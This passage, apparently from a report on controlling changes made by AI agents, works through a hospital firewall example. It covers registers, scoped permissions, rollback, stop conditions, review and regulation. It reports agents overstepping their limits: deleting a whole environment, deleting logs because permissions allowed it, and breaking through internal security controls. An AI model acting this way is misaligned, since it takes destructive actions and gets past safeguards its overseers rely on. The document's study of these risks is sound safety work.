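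The register must also work when several agents write to it at once. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that a shared log of claimed work cut the share of work that duplicated another agent's from 78% to 0%, while a file-based tracker lost entries when agents wrote to it simultaneously. This evidence is limited because Sarkar built the log himself and duplicated work is easier to prevent than conflicting work. Even so, a hospital should at least not keep its register in a shared spreadsheet.

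The hospital's agents would also have to declare both the files a job edits and the services it affects, because a tool that compares only the edited lines can miss a clash. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), two agents' work merged with no reported conflicts, but the functions one agent had added were gone.

A log of past work can even cause harm. When Mediratta and colleagues let the second agent see the first agent's edit history, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without it. The second agent often seems to have mistaken the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own task. A log for agents should therefore record the purpose of each change and who still needs it.

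If a second agent were moving the nurse-call system to a new server that evening, the register would show it. The original problem would not appear there, because a system in ordinary use has no open job.

### Permissions limited to the job

Limiting permissions carries over almost unchanged. An agent told to tighten one rule might also tidy the neighbouring rules, as Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate a whole environment. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

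In the hospital, narrow permissions would limit the damage to what one rule could cause but would not prevent it, because the engineer authorised the harmful edit. It would be better to let the agent propose a rule but not install it. A separate program would install the rule only if no connections were at risk or the owners of those at risk had agreed.

### Staged release and rollback

Installing a change in one place first is as useful for AI agents as for engineers, if someone decides in advance what counts as failure. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that a test of an agent specify the limits it must respect, the measurements that show a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for the rollback.

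The hospital could install the new rule on one ward and press a call button. This would probably catch the problem, but many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes, so the alarms might keep working until the nurse-call server next restarted, perhaps days later. Staff would have to restart the server's connection before pressing the button. They would also have to wait overnight to check the backups, and treat a silent monitoring screen as a failure rather than a sign that nothing is wrong.

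Rollback is easiest if the old version still exists. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) examined changes to an agent's own instructions and found that restoring a saved copy brought back its original behaviour. When an AI optimiser had to write an undo without seeing the old version, the behaviour did not fully return. Even restoring the saved copy could not undo what the changed agent had already done to users. Similarly, the hospital can restore a firewall rule in seconds, but this does not help a patient whose call for help went unanswered an hour earlier.

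Researchers have paid little attention to how an agent's changes can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing effects on outside systems were rarer. Some network equipment can restore the old settings automatically unless somebody confirms the new ones within a few minutes. This works even if the change cuts off the agent that made it, as the failure at Rogers cut off the company's engineers.

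### Stop conditions

ASD's ACSC recommends that an uncertain agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person. This is good advice, but it only works if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. The agent tightening the firewall has no reason to be uncertain, because the label supports what it is doing. OpenAI's agents also rarely gave up on tasks that none of its models had solved.

A program outside the agent should therefore enforce the limits. It could stop the job after two failed attempts, when monitoring data disappear, or when unidentified traffic appears. In the hospital, the loss of monitoring would stop the job soon after the change, probably before anyone noticed that the alarms had failed. The program should then restore the old rule, because an agent that keeps trying to fix its mistake makes it harder to see what happened.

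Computers can also reassess more often than people do. When a reviewer approves a job, a program can save the state of every system on the dependency list, then check those systems again just before the change and cancel the approval if anything relevant is different. At Chernobyl, the approval to isolate emergency cooling remained in force after the conditions for which the chief engineer had given it no longer held. An automatic check takes almost no effort to run, but if the list included irrelevant settings, the check would cancel so many approvals that staff would start renewing them without looking.

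### Independent review

The DORA survey gives reason to doubt the value of distant approval boards, and they are even less practical for agents because agents work so quickly. Other agents could review the work instead. ASD's ACSC recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones.

However, copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems. If a second copy shares 90% of the first one's misses, the chance of catching all ten problems rises from 60% with one reviewer to about 63%, using the earlier calculation. The 90% is a guess, but Zhao and colleagues also list shared false assumptions among the risks of using several agents. They suggest using different kinds of checks, assigning an agent to look for contrary evidence, and including a conventional program that gives the same answer every time. A different company's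 model should help somewhat, but not if both models rely on the same label.

A second agent that read the engineer's request, the label and the first agent's explanation would probably approve the hospital change. An agent that received only the two versions of the rule and the traffic records, and had to list the affected services itself, would have a good chance of catching the problem. The best reviewer would be the engineer who maintains the nurse-call system, who may know little about firewalls but would know that the alarms use this firewall.

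### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

The same controls matter when an agent changes a system to repair a fault. Companies that run online services keep engineers *on call*, ready to respond at any hour. Tane thinks agents should take over as first responders. He argues that companies set alerts only for serious signs because waking an engineer is disruptive. An agent could investigate thousands of weaker signs, such as a slight slowdown, and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled.

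Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will often succeed. He writes about software failures and worries that an agent will try to fix a complex fault it cannot handle. People who then step in have to understand the original fault, the agent's failed repairs and the behaviour of the agent itself, which may still be making changes. He thinks better models will make this worse, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. For example, OpenAI's agents broke through internal security controls to pursue their tasks, which he says would be unreasonable in a colleague.

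Part of the disagreement depends on whether Tane means that a person must approve each repair. At one point he writes that an agent should propose a fix and that the engineer's "job is to say yes or no". Hochstein's scenario could hardly happen then, since each change would wait for a person. But Tane also wants software that "fixes what it can", and his diagram of the process allows automatic repairs, to which Hochstein's objection does apply.

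There is little evidence that agents are ready to make such repairs. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could act. Researchers had tested one of those two in a study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other on benchmarks. Neither had been evaluated in a controlled comparison on a live service. On one benchmark the survey cites, agents named the right service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. This is especially worrying when a fault affects more than one system, because an agent that finds only one cause may repair one system and leave another broken.

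Agents are already useful for investigation. *Claude on call* describes how Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, as first responder when the company's software-building process fails. Claude starts by reading a log of past incidents and adds each new one itself. The log lets Claude use experience that a tired engineer might forget, but a wrong diagnosis in it could mislead later investigations.

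Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read-only access, having it investigate their noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often an engineer finds something the agent missed. This is a safe way to start, but a weak test of the agent. If the alert goes off 60 times and the agent misses nothing, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, by the approximation used earlier for clean records. Tane also recommends choosing an alert that everyone dismisses without reading, so most of the 60 will be false alarms, which show little about how the agent handles a serious fault.

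Hochstein has not shown that agents would increase total harm either. He gives no rate for the incidents he fears, and by catching faults early, agents might prevent more failures than they worsen. An online shop could reasonably accept some worse failures in exchange for fewer overall. For nurse-call alarms, staff should receive the alert while the agent investigates, and staff need a single command that stops the agent from making further changes.

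### Rules and guidance on AI-related changes

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies. It covers computers that control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and waterworks. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend putting an AI system's suggestions through the existing change management process, limiting its direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

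When a change affects several systems, this approach works only as well as the plant's existing process. If staff don't compare open jobs when they issue permits, they won't compare an AI system's suggestions with those jobs either. The agencies do recommend listing the components that rely on the AI, which would help when somebody changes the AI or switches it off.

The newer guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, deals with interactions more directly. The agencies recommend analysing the whole system with STPA, a method based on Leveson's STAMP model, because checking components separately can miss hazards that arise from their interactions. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A hospital that followed this advice would not let an agent change the nurse-call rule on its own, but its staff would first have to know what the rule carried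 to recognise the risk.

Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, a manufacturer can describe in advance how it intends to modify the AI in a medical device, how it will test each modification, and what the benefits and risks are. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application. The FDA expects the plan to assess how the modifications affect one another and the device's other functions, as well as their combined effect. This approach works well for interactions inside the device, but does not cover a hospital's changes to its network.

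The hospital could similarly define a kind of firewall change that an agent may make without asking, such as blocking connections that nobody has used for a year and no owner claims. It could also specify the tests the agent must run. The agent would refer anything outside those limits to a person.

The EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change to an AI system already in use that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Once those requirements apply, a high-risk system will need a new assessment after such a change, and a company that modifies someone else's system in this way can take on the provider's duties.

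The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers changes to an AI system, but not changes the system makes to other equipment. If the hospital's agent reconfigured a high-risk AI system that sorts emergency patients, the change might count as a substantial modification. When the agent cuts off the nurse-call alarms by editing an ordinary firewall, no AI system has changed, so the definition does not apply.
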